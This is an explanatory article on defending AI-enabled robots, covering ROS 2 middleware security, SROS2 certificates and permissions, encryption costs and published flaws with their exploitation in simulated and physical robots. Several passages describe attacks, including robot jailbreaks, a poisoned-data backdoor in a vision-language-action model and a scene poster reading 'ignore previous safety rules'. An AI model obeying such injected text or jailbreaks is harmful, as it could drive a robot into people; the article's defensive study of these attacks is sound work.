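# Defences for AI-enabled robots: runtime monitoring, perception hardening and the Robot Operating System security framework

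## How an AI-enabled robot is built and where it can be attacked

An AI-enabled robot is a machine whose movements depend on a learned model, usually a neural network trained on images or on recordings of the task. It can be a warehouse cart, a drone, a robot arm or a humanoid. *ROS 2 Robotic Systems Threat Model* (Moulard, Hortala and colleagues, 2019) defines a robotic system as one or more general-purpose computers with sensors, which record some physical property, and actuators, which produce motion. A robot therefore has the weaknesses of any networked computer. It also has some of its own, because its sensors take in whatever light or sound is around it and a wrong output can knock somebody over.

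Engineers defend these robots at different points. Middleware security checks which program sent a message, whether that program had permission, and whether anybody changed the message on the way. Runtime monitoring checks the robot's behaviour while it works. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, calls for monitors that catch abnormal sensor patterns, unsafe plans and motor commands outside physical limits. Perception hardening protects the robot's input by using sensors and vision models that are less affected by false laser echoes or misleading printed patterns.

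### From camera frame to wheel movement

Suppose a warehouse robot with two driven wheels carries crates between shelves. It has a camera and a LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. Four programs run it: a camera driver, a LiDAR driver, a learned planner and a motor controller. They exchange messages through Robot Operating System 2 (ROS 2), an open-source software framework that runs on top of an ordinary operating system.

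ROS 2 calls each of the four programs a node. According to ROS 2's beginner tutorial *Understanding nodes*, a node should have one purpose, such as controlling the wheel motors or publishing the readings of a laser range-finder. The textbook example from Runestone Academy divides a self-driving car in much the same way. This warehouse robot is fictional, but many similar robots exist. By 2022 the Canadian firm OTTO Motors ran fleets of over 100 robots in single buildings, and ROS 2 had coordinated more than 2 million hours of their operation, as Macenski, Foote and colleagues report in *Robot Operating System 2* (2022).

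The camera's image sensor turns light into numbers. The camera driver packs each frame into a message and publishes it on a topic, a named channel to which any other node can subscribe. Publishing is anonymous, meaning that the driver keeps no list of approved readers. Macenski and colleagues count this as an advantage because a developer can observe any topic by subscribing to it, without changing the rest of the robot. An intruder can do the same unless a further check prevents it.

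The middleware, the software layer that carries messages between nodes, then delivers the frame to the planner. The developers of ROS 2 built its middleware on the Data Distribution Service (DDS), a publish-subscribe standard already used in military, spacecraft and financial systems. They chose DDS over other messaging systems partly because it came with a security standard and partly because it lets nodes find each other directly over the network. ROS 1 relied on a central name server for that. Messages did not pass through the server, but if it failed, nodes could no longer find each other to set up new connections.

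A camera driver often publishes with the "best effort" setting, under which the middleware tries to deliver each frame only once, since the next frame makes a lost one obsolete. Delivery was quick when Macenski and colleagues sent 1,000 messages a second between separate processes on a desktop machine, with a 95th-percentile delay of under a millisecond for messages below 1 MB and 7.85 milliseconds at 8 MB.

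The planner combines the frame with the latest LiDAR scan and computes a forward speed *v* and a turning rate *ω*. It publishes both on another topic, called /cmd_vel ("command velocity") on many ROS robots. The motor controller subscribes to that topic and works out the wheel speeds. If the wheels are a distance *d* apart, the left wheel must run at *v* − *ωd*/2 and the right wheel at *v* + *ωd*/2. For *v* = 1 metre per second, *ω* = 0.4 radians per second and *d* = 0.5 metres, that gives 0.9 and 1.1 metres per second, and the robot curves gently to the left. The camera has moved by then, so the next frame shows the aisle from a slightly different position, and the loop starts again.

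Even a sophisticated planner controls the wheels only through those two numbers. Anyone who can write to /cmd_vel can drive the robot, and Moulard and colleagues list that topic among the things an attacker could abuse to damage a robot or hurt its users. The loop also makes mistakes accumulate, because a wrong turn changes what the camera records next, which can cause further errors.

In older designs, the planner might be a hand-written search over a map. Increasingly, it is a vision-language-action (VLA) model, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction ("take the blue crate to bay four") into robot movements. Feng and colleagues give as examples RT-2, which outputs actions as text tokens, the units a language model uses to write sentences, and OpenVLA, an open-source model trained on a large set of demonstrations. A VLA model can combine seeing, reasoning and motion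 planning in one network, which leaves engineers fewer places to insert a check and allows words to influence how the robot moves.

ROS 1 had no built-in authentication or encryption to protect this traffic, and Macenski and colleagues write that it had no built-in security mechanisms at all. This is mostly because ROS began as a framework for fast prototyping. *SROS2* (2022), a paper on the security tools for ROS 2, explains that security was not a priority in the first version. Deng, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *On the (In)Security of Secure ROS2*, call systems built on ROS "extremely vulnerable" as a result. A project named SROS did add security to ROS 1, but its developers found it hard to maintain. ROS 2 can use DDS Security, an extension of DDS that adds authentication, access control and encryption. Users have to enable it, and they can configure it with the SROS2 tools.

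### Four layers

Feng and colleagues sort the parts of a robot, and the services behind it, into four layers. Applied to the warehouse robot, their scheme looks like this:

| Layer | Contents | In the warehouse robot | Link to the layer above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical interaction | Sensors, actuators, power supply, low-level communication | Camera, LiDAR, motors, battery | Device drivers, buses and electrical signals |
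| System and middleware | Operating system, drivers, middleware | The two sensor drivers, ROS 2 and DDS | ROS 2 topics |
| Algorithm and decision | Perception, planning, control, large models | Learned planner, motor-control software | Remote interfaces, update and telemetry links |
| Cloud and data | Training, datasets, software updates, fleet data | Training servers, update service | None |

Those who proposed the four-layer scheme acknowledge that other divisions are possible. *SoK*, a review of humanoid security by Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025), uses seven layers, including one solely for interaction between people and the robot. The four-layer scheme places spoken instructions under algorithms and decisions, where they are easier to overlook.

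The layers are mainly useful for tracing how an attack spreads. A false laser echo enters at the physical layer, the perception software two layers up reports an obstacle, and the planner sends a brake command back down to the wheels. If an unauthenticated program instead joins the DDS network and publishes a velocity, the motor controller executes it without involving the learned planner. Harm can also start at the top layer, as when a poisoned recording enters the training data and leaves a backdoor in a VLA model's weights that a particular scene triggers long afterwards. Feng and colleagues offer these chains as illustrations and do not give figures for how often each occurs.

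Research has rarely followed attacks across layers. Surve and colleagues reviewed 89 studies and extracted 39 attacks and 35 defences from them. About a third of the studies dealt with ROS or DDS security, generally with the middleware on its own. Only a few of the 89 examined an attack that crossed from one subsystem into another.

### Safety and security

Safety traditionally concerns accidents, such as those caused by a worn brake, a dirty lens or a bug, while security concerns deliberate harm by people. A contributor to the Open Robotics forum thread *How susceptible is ros2 to cyber attacks?* described safety as keeping the robot from harming the people and things around it, and security as keeping those people and things from altering what the robot does.

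If a camera and a LiDAR each miss an obstacle once in a thousand times, and their failures are independent, both will miss it together about once in a million times. That is a good argument for fitting both sensors, as long as the failures are accidental. If an attacker deceives both at the same moment, the failures are no longer independent and the one-in-a-million estimate doesn't apply.

On a robot the two concerns often meet in one event. Feng and colleagues use LiDAR spoofing, in which somebody feeds the sensor false laser signals that it accepts as real. It is a security incident because a person did it and a safety incident because the robot may crash, and an unlucky reflection can cause the same error with nobody to blame. Moulard and colleagues put both kinds of trouble in a single table. They score each threat from 1 to 3 for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users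 and discoverability. A user who misconfigures the robot by accident scores 15, the maximum, and so does an attacker who writes to a communication channel without authorisation. (These are judgements in a draft document, so they rank worries; nobody measured them.)

Protecting against one danger can also expose the robot to the other. The same table includes an attacker who sends malicious commands to trigger the emergency stop, which leaves the warehouse robot safe but idle. Conversely, encryption and authentication add delay, which Feng and colleagues warn can be dangerous in a real-time control loop.

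### Five attackers

How much a defence is worth depends on what the attacker already has. Five cases need separate treatment.

An outsider who has joined the warehouse Wi-Fi but holds no keys can still copy the camera pictures or send velocities to the wheels of a ROS 2 robot running without its security features. Moulard and colleagues point out that any node on such a robot can take any name, listen to any topic and publish to any topic. Middleware security exists largely to add the missing authentication. It does not prevent jamming, because an attacker needs no keys to drown out a radio link. The threat model lists jamming as impossible to mitigate on the TurtleBot 3, a small educational robot with no second long-range link.

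A compromised node with valid credentials is harder to stop. It belongs on the robot and its signatures are genuine, but an attacker has taken it over or a dishonest supplier provided it. Moulard and colleagues imagine a robot that follows a tracked object at a speed proportional to its distance. A malicious tracker reports that the object is very far away, and the robot suddenly accelerates and hurts the user. Every message is properly authenticated, but the reported distance is false.

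Narrow permissions help somewhat. They would let a hijacked camera driver in the warehouse robot publish false pictures but not velocities. A hijacked planner could still publish velocities, since that is its job. A planner with poisoned weights poses much the same problem, because it holds valid keys and issues bad commands. Another participant in *How susceptible is ros2 to cyber attacks?* preferred to secure the computers and not worry much about ROS itself, and compared this to locking the outside doors of a house but not the inside ones. That may be a reasonable defence against the outsider, but it leaves the rest of the ROS system open to a compromised node.

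An attacker who alters what the sensors receive needs no network access. Such attacks use printed patterns, projected light or false laser echoes. Feng and colleagues list the effects researchers have obtained, including phantom obstacles, real obstacles that vanish from the detector's output, and drones that become unstable. In their threat table, Moulard and colleagues treat sensor spoofing mostly as tampering with the sensor or its wiring, and recommend device identifiers and signed data. These measures are sensible against tampering, but they cannot help when an intact camera records a deceptive scene, because the camera driver will sign and encrypt that image like any other. The remaining defences are perception hardening or a monitor that detects when two sensors disagree.

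An attacker can also be the person who instructs the robot in words, who may well be an authorised user. A jailbreak is a prompt that leads a language model to do something its safety training should make it refuse. Researchers have tried RoboPAIR, an automated method for producing jailbreaks, on a self-driving system, a ground robot and a four-legged robot. Feng and colleagues conclude that guardrails designed for text do not automatically carry over to machines that move. Instructions can also reach the robot indirectly, through a document, a QR code or a sign. Feng and colleagues give the example of a poster that reads "ignore previous safety rules", which is harmless to a classical robot but could affect one whose model treats text in the scene as an instruction. Such a poster enters through the camera but works as an instruction, so this section groups it with attacks made through instructions.

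Passwords and signatures cannot establish that a command is safe here, because its source may be authorised to give it. Feng and colleagues propose treating a language model's output as an untrusted suggestion that an independent check must approve before the robot moves. Surve and colleagues found few practical, validated defences for this part of a robot.

The last type of attacker is an intruder with root access, which means full control of a computer's operating system. This intruder can read the private keys that ROS 2 security stores on the local disk, shut down a monitor that runs on the same machine, or delete the joint limits from the file that describes the robot's body. Root access is sometimes easy to get. Moulard and colleagues observe that many system images come with a default username and password for an account with administrative rights, and the TurtleBot 3 they analysed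 initially ran ROS 2 as root.

Software on the compromised computer offers little protection at that point, so the remaining defences sit in hardware or on a separate machine. Secure boot verifies each piece of start-up software before running it, which makes a tampered operating system harder to install. Feng and colleagues want stopping functions that still work after an attacker has taken over the main controller. An independent emergency-stop circuit on the warehouse robot could still halt the wheels, though the intruder would still have the camera images and the keys.

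## SROS2: authentication, encryption and access control for a ROS 2 robot

With the SROS2 tools, a developer gives each program on a ROS 2 robot a certificate, a list of the topics it may use and the keys to encrypt its messages. SROS2 only prepares the files, and DDS Security reads them when the robot's programs start and encrypts the messages.

To protect ROS 1, some researchers attached authentication codes to messages, some put a gateway in front of the ROS interface to check a permission token before each operation, and others changed ROS to send its traffic over IPsec, which encrypts network connections. According to *SROS2*, by Víctor Mayoral-Vilches and three colleagues, these approaches tended to be inflexible or hard to use, and some had a single point of failure. The SROS project (SROS1) then built modern cryptography into the core code of ROS 1 and added tools so that developers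 would not have to get the cryptography right on their own. Ruffin White and Gianluca Caiazza worked on both SROS1 and SROS2.

DDS already provided the cryptography for ROS 2, so the main remaining problem was usability. The SROS2 team cites a survey of the ROS community in which 73% of participants thought they had invested too little in protecting their robots, while only 26% had invested. The team attributes this gap partly to security tools that were too hard to use. That is plausible, since 73% also said their organisations were open to investing, but a shortage of money could also explain these numbers.

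### Certificates, enclaves and switches

DDS Security defines five plug-ins, and ROS 2 uses three of them. According to *ROS 2 DDS-Security integration* (Fazzari, 2019), the authentication plug-in establishes which program is at the other end of a connection, the access-control plug-in controls what that program may do, and the cryptographic plug-in encrypts, decrypts and signs. ROS 2 leaves out the plug-ins for logging security events and tagging data because they are optional in the standard and some DDS products lack them.

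Authentication relies on certificates, each of which ties a name, such as /planner, to a public key. A certificate authority vouches for the pair by signing it. SROS2 sets up an identity authority, which signs these certificates, and a permissions authority, which signs the files that list what each program may do. According to ROS 2's security documentation, one certificate often fills both roles. This is simpler to manage, but anyone who steals that authority's private key can then create identities for new programs and grant them permissions.

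The tools store a program's credentials in an enclave, which is a folder with six files:

| File | Contents |
|---|---|
| identity_ca.cert.pem | Certificate of the identity authority |
| cert.pem | The enclave's own certificate |
| key.pem | The enclave's private key |
| permissions_ca.cert.pem | Certificate of the permissions authority |
| governance.p7s | Security rules for the whole network of programs |
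| permissions.p7s | Topics that this enclave may use |

The six do not include the private keys of the two authorities, so an owner can keep those keys on a computer away from the robot. An intruder with root access to the robot could then steal the planner's identity but could not create a new one.

According to ROS 2's design page on enclaves, an enclave can cover a single process, a user account, a whole robot or a swarm. Larger enclaves leave fewer files to manage, but every program in an enclave has the same rights.

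Three environment variables, which a program reads when it starts, control these security features. ROS_SECURITY_ENABLE turns security on only if its value is exactly "true" in lower case, so a developer who types "True" gets no security. ROS_SECURITY_KEYSTORE holds the location of the enclaves. ROS_SECURITY_STRATEGY determines whether a program can start when its enclave is missing. The value "Enforce" selects strict mode, which prevents the program from starting. In permissive mode, the default, the program starts without any security features.

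Permissive mode is convenient during development, but it can hide mistakes. Secured programs do not communicate with unsecured ones, so if one enclave is missing, its program starts unsecured and cannot reach the rest of the robot. If a typo in the keystore path prevents every enclave from being found, all the programs start unsecured and the robot appears to work normally. A robot in service should therefore run in strict mode.

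### How two secured nodes meet

Suppose the planner and the motor controller of the warehouse robot run in separate processes, each with its own enclave. DDS represents each process on the network as a participant. Once the two participants have discovered each other, they exchange three messages, which Kim, Smereka and colleagues (2018), in *Security and Performance Considerations in ROS 2*, set out:

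1. The planner sends a request with its certificate, a public key for key agreement and a nonce, which is a random number for one-time use.
2. The motor controller replies with its own certificate and key-agreement key, the planner's nonce and a nonce of its own, and signs the whole reply.
3. The planner sends back both nonces with its signature.

Each side checks the other's certificate against the identity authority's certificate in its own enclave. Anyone could copy a certificate, so each side also uses a signature to prove that it holds the matching private key. The nonces are new each time, so an eavesdropper cannot replay a recorded handshake. Kim and colleagues checked the handshake with ProVerif, a program that searches cryptographic protocols for logical errors, and found none.

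The planner and the motor controller also need a shared secret that they never send over the network, which they get through Diffie-Hellman key agreement. Both use the same prime number *p* and base *g*. The planner generates a secret number *a* and sends the remainder of *g*^*a* after division by *p*, and the motor controller does the same with its own secret *b*. Each then raises the number it received to the power of its own secret and takes the remainder again, so both get the remainder of *g*^(*ab*) after division by *p*.

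With *p* = 23, *g* = 5, *a* = 3 and *b* = 7, the planner sends 10 and the motor controller sends 17. The planner then computes 17³ and the motor controller computes 10⁷, and both get a remainder of 14 when they divide by 23. An eavesdropper who saw the 10 and the 17 could find the secrets by trial here, but that is not feasible with the 2,048-bit primes in DDS Security. The standard also offers a version based on elliptic curves. Both sides feed the shared secret and the two nonces into a key-derivation function, which produces the master secrets for their session.

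Kim and colleagues objected that the Diffie-Hellman keys were fixed in the certificates. An attacker who recorded months of the robot's traffic and then stole one long-term private key could decrypt all of it. They recommended fresh keys for every connection. Four years later, *SROS2* described the elliptic-curve version as "ephemeral", meaning it uses fresh keys, so the objection may no longer apply to that version.

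The governance and permissions files determine whether a program with a valid identity may use a topic. The governance file that SROS2 generates shuts out participants that cannot authenticate, encrypts discovery messages and applies access control to every topic. The permissions file lists the rights of one enclave. Participants send each other these permissions during discovery (Brodie, Hornburg and colleagues, 2026, *Design and Benchmarking of the Data Distribution Service*), so a receiver can check a sender's rights for itself. The permissions authority signs both files, so any edit to either one invalidates its signature. The permissions file contains the name from the enclave's certificate, so the camera driver cannot present the planner's file as its own.

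The planner then encrypts its velocity commands with AES-GCM, which combines the AES cipher with an authentication tag. The tag is a short code that depends on the encrypted message and the secret key. The motor controller recomputes the tag for each message it receives and discards the message if the two tags differ, as they will if an attacker has changed even one bit in transit. For messages that don't need to be secret, the related AES-GMAC method produces a tag without encrypting the message.

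### Which programs may drive the wheels

A developer writes permissions in ROS terms, with the names of nodes and topics, and SROS2 converts them into DDS permissions. For the warehouse robot, with each node in its own process, a sensible policy would look like this:

| Node | May publish on | May subscribe to |
|---|---|---|
| Camera driver | /image | Nothing |
| LiDAR driver | /scan | Nothing |
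| Planner | /cmd_vel | /image, /scan |
| Motor controller | Nothing | /cmd_vel |

An outsider on the warehouse Wi-Fi now tries to send a velocity command of 2 metres per second. The outsider has no certificate from the identity authority, so it cannot complete the handshake. Forging one of the planner's packets also fails, because the outsider cannot compute a correct tag without the session key. The motor controller discards the forged packet, so the wheels do not respond.

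A hijacked camera driver can complete the authentication handshake because its certificate is genuine. But its permissions do not include publishing on /cmd_vel, so the motor controller does not accept velocity commands from it.

If the attacker has taken over the planner, the motor controller accepts the same command of 2 metres per second, even if a worker is standing in the way. The certificate is valid, the permissions cover /cmd_vel and the tag is correct. The controller would also accept the command if the planner sent it by mistake. DDS Security does not check whether a speed is dangerous, so a separate monitor that reads the contents of messages has to enforce any speed limit.

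The permissions are also fairly coarse. Brodie and colleagues designed a DDS network for farm machinery in which several implements (machines attached to a tractor) shared one topic with the tractor's controller. DDS access control cannot restrict a program to part of the data within a topic, so each implement could have read and written the others' data. They therefore divided the topic into partitions, which can have separate permissions. A fleet of warehouse robots that shared one command topic would need partitions too, or a separate topic for each robot.

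SROS2 also assigns rights to processes rather than to individual nodes. Developers can load several ROS 2 nodes into one process, where the nodes share a single participant (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *The Three Dimensions of ROS 2 Middleware*). If the camera driver and the planner ran in one process, they would share an enclave, and a hijacked camera driver could publish velocities after all.

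### Securing a TurtleBot3

The SROS2 team demonstrated the tools on a simulated TurtleBot3, which has two driven wheels and a LiDAR that scans in one horizontal plane. The robot ran Navigation2, which plans paths and steers the robot along them, and SLAM Toolbox, which builds a map while locating the robot on it. Many industrial robots run similar software, so this demonstration is more informative than one with two toy nodes would be.

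The team's method has six steps: modelling, authentication, authorisation, generation, deployment and monitoring. In the modelling step, the developer works out who might attack the robot and which nodes need to exchange which messages. In the next two steps, the developer decides how programs prove their identity and what each may do.

SROS2 can draft much of a robot's access control policy by recording which nodes publish and subscribe to which topics while the robot runs. For this recording, the developer launches the robot on a controlled network with security off. A robot that already operates on an untrusted network can instead use temporary keys from the start, with only access control turned off. A single command then converts the policy into certificates, keys and signed permissions files.

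The first draft of an access control policy often lacks permissions the robot needs, because SROS2 records only the connections that exist at one instant and can miss brief requests between nodes. A node that requests a new route once a minute, for example, will probably not be doing so at that instant, so the policy leaves out its permission. When the developer turns access control on, ROS 2 denies the request and navigation fails. The paper *SROS2* recommends relaunching the secured robot, reading the denials in the log, adding the missing permissions and repeating this until everything works.

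Learning permissions this way is risky because the draft policy allows everything the robot did during the recording. If a malicious node was already publishing on /cmd_vel, the draft lets it continue. Somebody who understands the robot has to read the policy before the permissions authority signs it.

The developer also has to decide how strict the access rules should be. Some node names contain sequence numbers, and robots may join or leave a fleet, so a fixed list of names can stop working. In such cases the team accepts wildcards, which match many names at once. Elsewhere it prefers fixed rules because they are easier to understand and less likely to grant access by accident. Navigation2's planning nodes depend heavily on one another, so the team suggests putting them in one enclave and keeping perception and control in others. It admits that users get little guidance on these choices.

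Deployment means copying the files to the robot without exposing the private keys, and SROS2 had no special tool for this in 2022. The team also acknowledged a gap in replacing keys and certificates during a robot's lifetime, and updates to permissions have had security flaws of their own. According to Canonical's *ROS 2 Humble security*, the Humble release of ROS 2 added certificate revocation lists. An owner can use one to cancel a certificate before it expires, for instance after a robot is stolen.

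For the last step, monitoring, SROS2 includes tools that decode DDS network packets and match them to known flaws. The developer goes back to modelling whenever the robot changes or somebody discovers a new flaw.

The case shows that a developer can apply these tools to a realistic navigation robot. It is weaker evidence of the finished robot's security, because the team did not attack it. The team also did not report how many rounds of correction the policy needed, which would have helped readers judge the claim of usability.

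### What the encryption costs

Kim and colleagues measured how SROS2 affected latency and throughput on Ardent Apalone, an early release of ROS 2. They ran ROS 2 in virtual machines on two computers, one with a 2.8 GHz Intel i5 processor and the other with a 1.1 GHz Intel N4200. They connected the two by cable and then by Wi-Fi, sent messages of 16 to 12,000 bytes, and repeated each latency test 1,000 times. Over the cable, SROS2 almost doubled latency in some cases, and the added delay grew with message size. Over Wi-Fi, it cut throughput almost in half.

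For comparison, they sent unsecured ROS 2 messages through a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted tunnel between computers, using OpenVPN software. This was considerably faster than SROS2 in most cases. They recommended a VPN for simple setups, such as one robot and one controller.

In *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity*, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) found the opposite ranking. Over a million samples, DDS Security raised the mean latency of ROS 2 messages to 1.55 times that of unsecured messages, a VPN to 3.06 times, and the two together to 4.19 times. His description of the test omits the computers and the message size, so it is hard to tell why the ranking changed. DDS Security may have become faster since 2018, or the VPN may have suited the older set-up better.

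A VPN also protects against fewer attacks than DDS Security, because it authenticates computers and every program on those computers is usually trusted. A hijacked camera driver could still send velocity commands. Mayoral-Vilches nevertheless recommends a VPN as an additional layer for now, because he considers DDS Security too immature to rely on.

In 2026, Brodie and colleagues tested Fast DDS 3.6.1, the default middleware of ROS 2, without ROS 2 on small embedded computers. They used Apalis iMX8 boards with six processor cores running at 1.2 to 1.6 GHz, connected by gigabit Ethernet. Each board sent 40-byte updates as fast as it could. The table gives the mean number of updates that a board received per second, first for two boards with best-effort delivery and then for three boards with reliable delivery, in which the middleware resends lost messages.

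| Security setting | Two boards, best effort | Three boards, reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Security plug-ins not loaded | 22,020 | 7,820 |
| Plug-ins loaded, no protection | 18,900 | 11,000 |
| Signing | 6,520 | 2,470 |
| Encryption | 4,980 | 1,710 |

Small differences in this table probably mean little, because the second column appears to show the network getting faster when the plug-ins are loaded, which should not happen. Signing causes a much larger drop and accounts for most of the loss in both columns, so a developer who dropped encryption but kept signing would not gain much speed. The drop may be large partly because DDS can protect the data, the submessage around the data and the whole packet separately. Both this test and SROS2's default governance file turn on all three, so a tiny update goes through the cryptography three times.

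The delay that encryption adds hardly matters for velocity commands. In the two-board test, the average time per update rose from about 45 microseconds without security to about 200 with encryption. On a similar board, a planner that sends 20 commands a second would spend roughly 3 extra milliseconds of every second, or 0.3% of the time.

Encryption overhead matters more for a robot that sends thousands of small messages a second. In *Real-Time Patient Monitoring with Heterogeneous Systems Using DDS-Based Communication* (2026), a test of DDS for medical devices, encryption over Ethernet noticeably delayed 32-byte messages, because each message carries a fixed overhead regardless of size. It also reduced throughput for small messages. When the sender combined small messages into batches, throughput reached several hundred megabits per second, with almost no difference between secured and unsecured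 traffic. Batching would suit a stream of logged readings better than velocity commands, which should not wait for a batch to fill.

Kim and colleagues, Mayoral-Vilches, and Brodie and colleagues measured latency or throughput but did not report processor load. This omission matters for robots because a learned planner may already keep the processor busy. The fall in throughput on the Apalis boards suggests that security uses considerable processor time at high message rates, but a developer would have to measure the load on their own robot.

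### Lyrical Luth and Zenoh

Security is still off by default in the current release of ROS 2, Lyrical Luth, which came out on 22 May 2026. Its developers will support it until May 2031, according to the ROS 2 Release Team's *ROS 2 Lyrical Luth Released!*

Fast DDS remains the default middleware, according to *ROS 2 Lyrical Luth and 11 Years of Fast DDS* by its maker, eProsima. The release notes in ROS 2's *Lyrical Luth* also list RTI Connext, Eclipse Cyclone DDS and Eclipse Zenoh at Tier 1, the highest level of support. According to ROS 2's *Setting up security*, SROS2 can work with any secure middleware, but each middleware's level of support for it varies between ROS 2 releases.

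Fast DDS, Connext and Cyclone DDS all implement the DDS standard. Zenoh is a different protocol, designed for unreliable networks such as Wi-Fi, and it reached Tier 1 with the 2025 release, Kilted Kaiju. The ROSCon slides for *RMW Zenoh* list access control, authentication and encryption among the requirements for an alternative to DDS. Zenoh meets these three requirements differently from DDS Security.

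The Zenoh protocol does not encrypt or sign messages itself. According to Zenoh's *Security*, that protection comes from the underlying connection, for instance TLS, the protocol that secures web pages. With ordinary TLS, only the server must prove its identity. Zenoh's *TLS authentication* also describes a mutual mode in which both sides present certificates. A robot needs the mutual mode because its router could not otherwise verify which program was connecting.

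Access control is a separate mechanism, and developers can reuse their SROS2 policies for it. The program in ROS Index's *zenoh_security_tools* reads an SROS2 policy and writes configuration files for Zenoh. ROS 2's changelog dates its addition to June 2025. If the developer also supplies the policy's enclaves, the program adds their certificates and switches the connections to TLS. With a policy alone, as in one of the examples in ROS 2's *zenoh security tools*, the robot has access control but no certificates. This is enough for trying out a policy on a desk, but it leaves messages unencrypted and their senders unverified.

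TLS secures each connection separately, so a message that passes through an intermediary is not protected all the way from one participant to another, as it is with DDS Security. Lee and colleagues note that ROS 2 users commonly run a Zenoh router, which helps programs find each other and forwards data between them. The router decrypts each message it receives over TLS and encrypts it again for the next connection. An intruder who took over the router could therefore read the camera images or change a velocity command on its way to the wheels, even though every connection was encrypted. The computer that runs the router needs at least as much protection as the one that runs the planner.

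## Flaws found in SROS2 and DDS Security

Several research teams have looked for ways around the protections that SROS2 enables. Most of the problems they found involve permissions that remain valid after they are no longer needed, or information that leaks before encryption starts or through channels it doesn't cover. They found few faults in the cryptography itself. Software patches can fix only some of the flaws, which variously lie in the DDS Security standard, the products that implement it, default settings and the way owners deploy their robots.

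Deng and colleagues examined three releases of ROS 2 (Eloquent, Foxy and Galactic) and found the same four flaws in all of them. They assumed that the fleet's owner had configured everything correctly and kept the certificate authority's keys safe, but that one robot belonged to the attacker. That robot holds a valid certificate, so SROS2 can restrict it only through permissions.

### From 500,000 lines of code to 23 functions

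ROS 2 has more than 500,000 lines of code in three programming languages, too many to reason about at once. Deng and colleagues built a graph of the code's function calls and data flows, then followed the messages through it to narrow the code to 1,283 functions. Next, they removed functions that only check for errors, such as an invalid node, because these checks either let the program continue or stop it and don't change which nodes can communicate. They picked 23 of the remaining 89 functions by hand as critical.

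They described the behaviour of these functions in CSP#, a formal language for programs that run at the same time. Their model contains the owner who sets permissions, the nodes and their DDS participants. A model checker is a program that explores the states such a model can reach and tests rules in each of them. Deng and colleagues wrote six rules, based on the ROS 2 threat model by Moulard and colleagues. One of them requires that, for every node *i* and topic *j*,

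always *o*(*i*, *j*) = *p*(*i*, *j*)

where *o* is the publishing right that the owner has set (1 for yes, 0 for no) and *p* is the right that the participant applies. If the checker reaches a state in which *o* is 0 and *p* is still 1, it prints the sequence of events that led there.

The modelled robot had only two nodes and two topics, which kept the number of states manageable. The owner's table has three yes-or-no entries for each node-topic pair, so for this robot it can take 2¹² = 4,096 forms. For ten nodes and ten topics, it could take 2³⁰⁰ forms, a number with 91 digits.

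Any violation the checker finds should be real, because every event in the model corresponds to a function in the code. Deng and colleagues also traced the violations back to the code and exploited three of the four flaws on running robots. But finding no violations would not have shown that ROS 2 was secure, since no algorithm can settle the question for every possible number of nodes and topics. The model also leaves out errors inside a single function and leaks through timing. The team found one timing leak by hand. DDS sends each subscriber a separate copy of a message, so several packets of similar length leave the same machine at almost the same moment. An eavesdropper can use this pattern to draw conclusions about the subscribers, even though the packets are encrypted.

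### Four flaws in how SROS2 handles permissions and privacy

Suppose the warehouse's cleaning robot works in zone A on Monday and in zone B from Tuesday. The owner signs a new permissions file for Tuesday that no longer covers the doors of zone A.

When SROS2 replaces a permissions file on a robot's disk, the old file remains valid. A malicious robot can keep presenting it, because the check verifies that the certificate authority signed the file but not whether a newer one exists.

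New permissions also take effect late, because DDS loads them only when a participant starts. The owner therefore depends on the cleaning robot to restart its own nodes, and a malicious robot can keep Monday's permissions by not restarting them.

The default settings leaked information because they signed each network packet as a whole without encrypting it. Anyone within radio range could read which participants a packet travelled between and map the nodes and topics. Other developers had already reported this problem, and patches existed, but the mainstream version of ROS 2 did not yet include them when Deng and colleagues wrote.

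The last flaw is that permissions files can expose information about other robots. Each robot stores its file in plain text, and most of the files in ROS 2's official projects listed more than the robot needed. For example, a cleaning robot's file could reveal which topics the delivery robots use. Owners who copy these files expose the same kind of information.

An owner would have trouble noticing any of this. Messages do not identify their publisher, and SROS2 keeps no log of security events.

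### Blocked doors, collisions and a map of the clinic

Deng and colleagues tested the flaws on three simulated sites from Open Robotics, where robots of different types share tasks under a central controller. At an airport terminal, a cleaning robot kept its expired permissions as it moved between regions, until it had access to every topic that the cleaning tasks used, including the controls of the automatic doors. It closed doors to block the other robots, which kept them from finishing their work.

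On a simulated campus, a robot that had not restarted kept the right to publish another robot's GPS position. It published a false position, and the controller planned a route from there. The other robot followed that route from its real position and crashed into obstacles. In a clinic, the unencrypted packet information let the attacker record the other robots' locations every minute and work out that one was patrolling between the nurses' rooms and another was making deliveries.

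The physical test used three TurtleBot3 robots and a warehouse task that ran partly in Amazon's cloud. False positions again misled the controller, and the victim robot drove into walls and other robots. When the team switched on the victim's own obstacle avoidance, the robot stopped instead, because the controller's commands contradicted what its sensors detected. This simple local check prevented collisions, but the attacker could still halt the work. The paper describes these outcomes without counting them, so it shows that the attacks are possible but gives little evidence of how reliably they succeed.

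### Private broadcast encryption

The owner could address each flaw separately by issuing new certificates whenever the policy changes, making all participants leave and rejoin, and correcting the defaults. Deng and colleagues doubt that this would fully solve the problems with old permissions, because the owner cannot keep checking what each robot is running on an unreliable network. They propose that the other robots enforce policy changes instead.

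In the proposed private broadcast encryption scheme, the sender encrypts a message once with a random key. It encrypts that key separately for each permitted recipient, attaches the results and signs the package. The recipient recovers the key, decrypts the message and checks the sender's signature key against a list from the owner. If the cleaning robot loses its right to publish on a topic, the others remove it from their lists and discard its messages, whichever permissions file it holds. If it loses the right to subscribe, senders stop encrypting the key for it.

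The attached entries carry no names, which keeps the recipients private. A recipient finds its entry using the arithmetic of the Diffie-Hellman exchange. It has a secret number *α* and has published *g*^*α*. The sender picks a new number *t* for each message, attaches *g*^*t*, and labels the entry with a hash (a kind of digital fingerprint) of *g*^(*tα*). With the small numbers from the earlier example (*p* = 23, *g* = 5, *α* = 3, *t* = 7), the sender attaches 17. Both sides compute 14, and the recipient looks for the hash of 14. With numbers of realistic size, an outsider cannot tell whose entry it is.

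This defence stopped the attacks on the TurtleBots and added about 4 milliseconds to each message. The delay hardly grew when one publisher served up to eight subscribers, but it added up along a chain of messages. It would total roughly 8 milliseconds from camera to planner to motor controller, which is tolerable for a planner that sends a command every 50 milliseconds.

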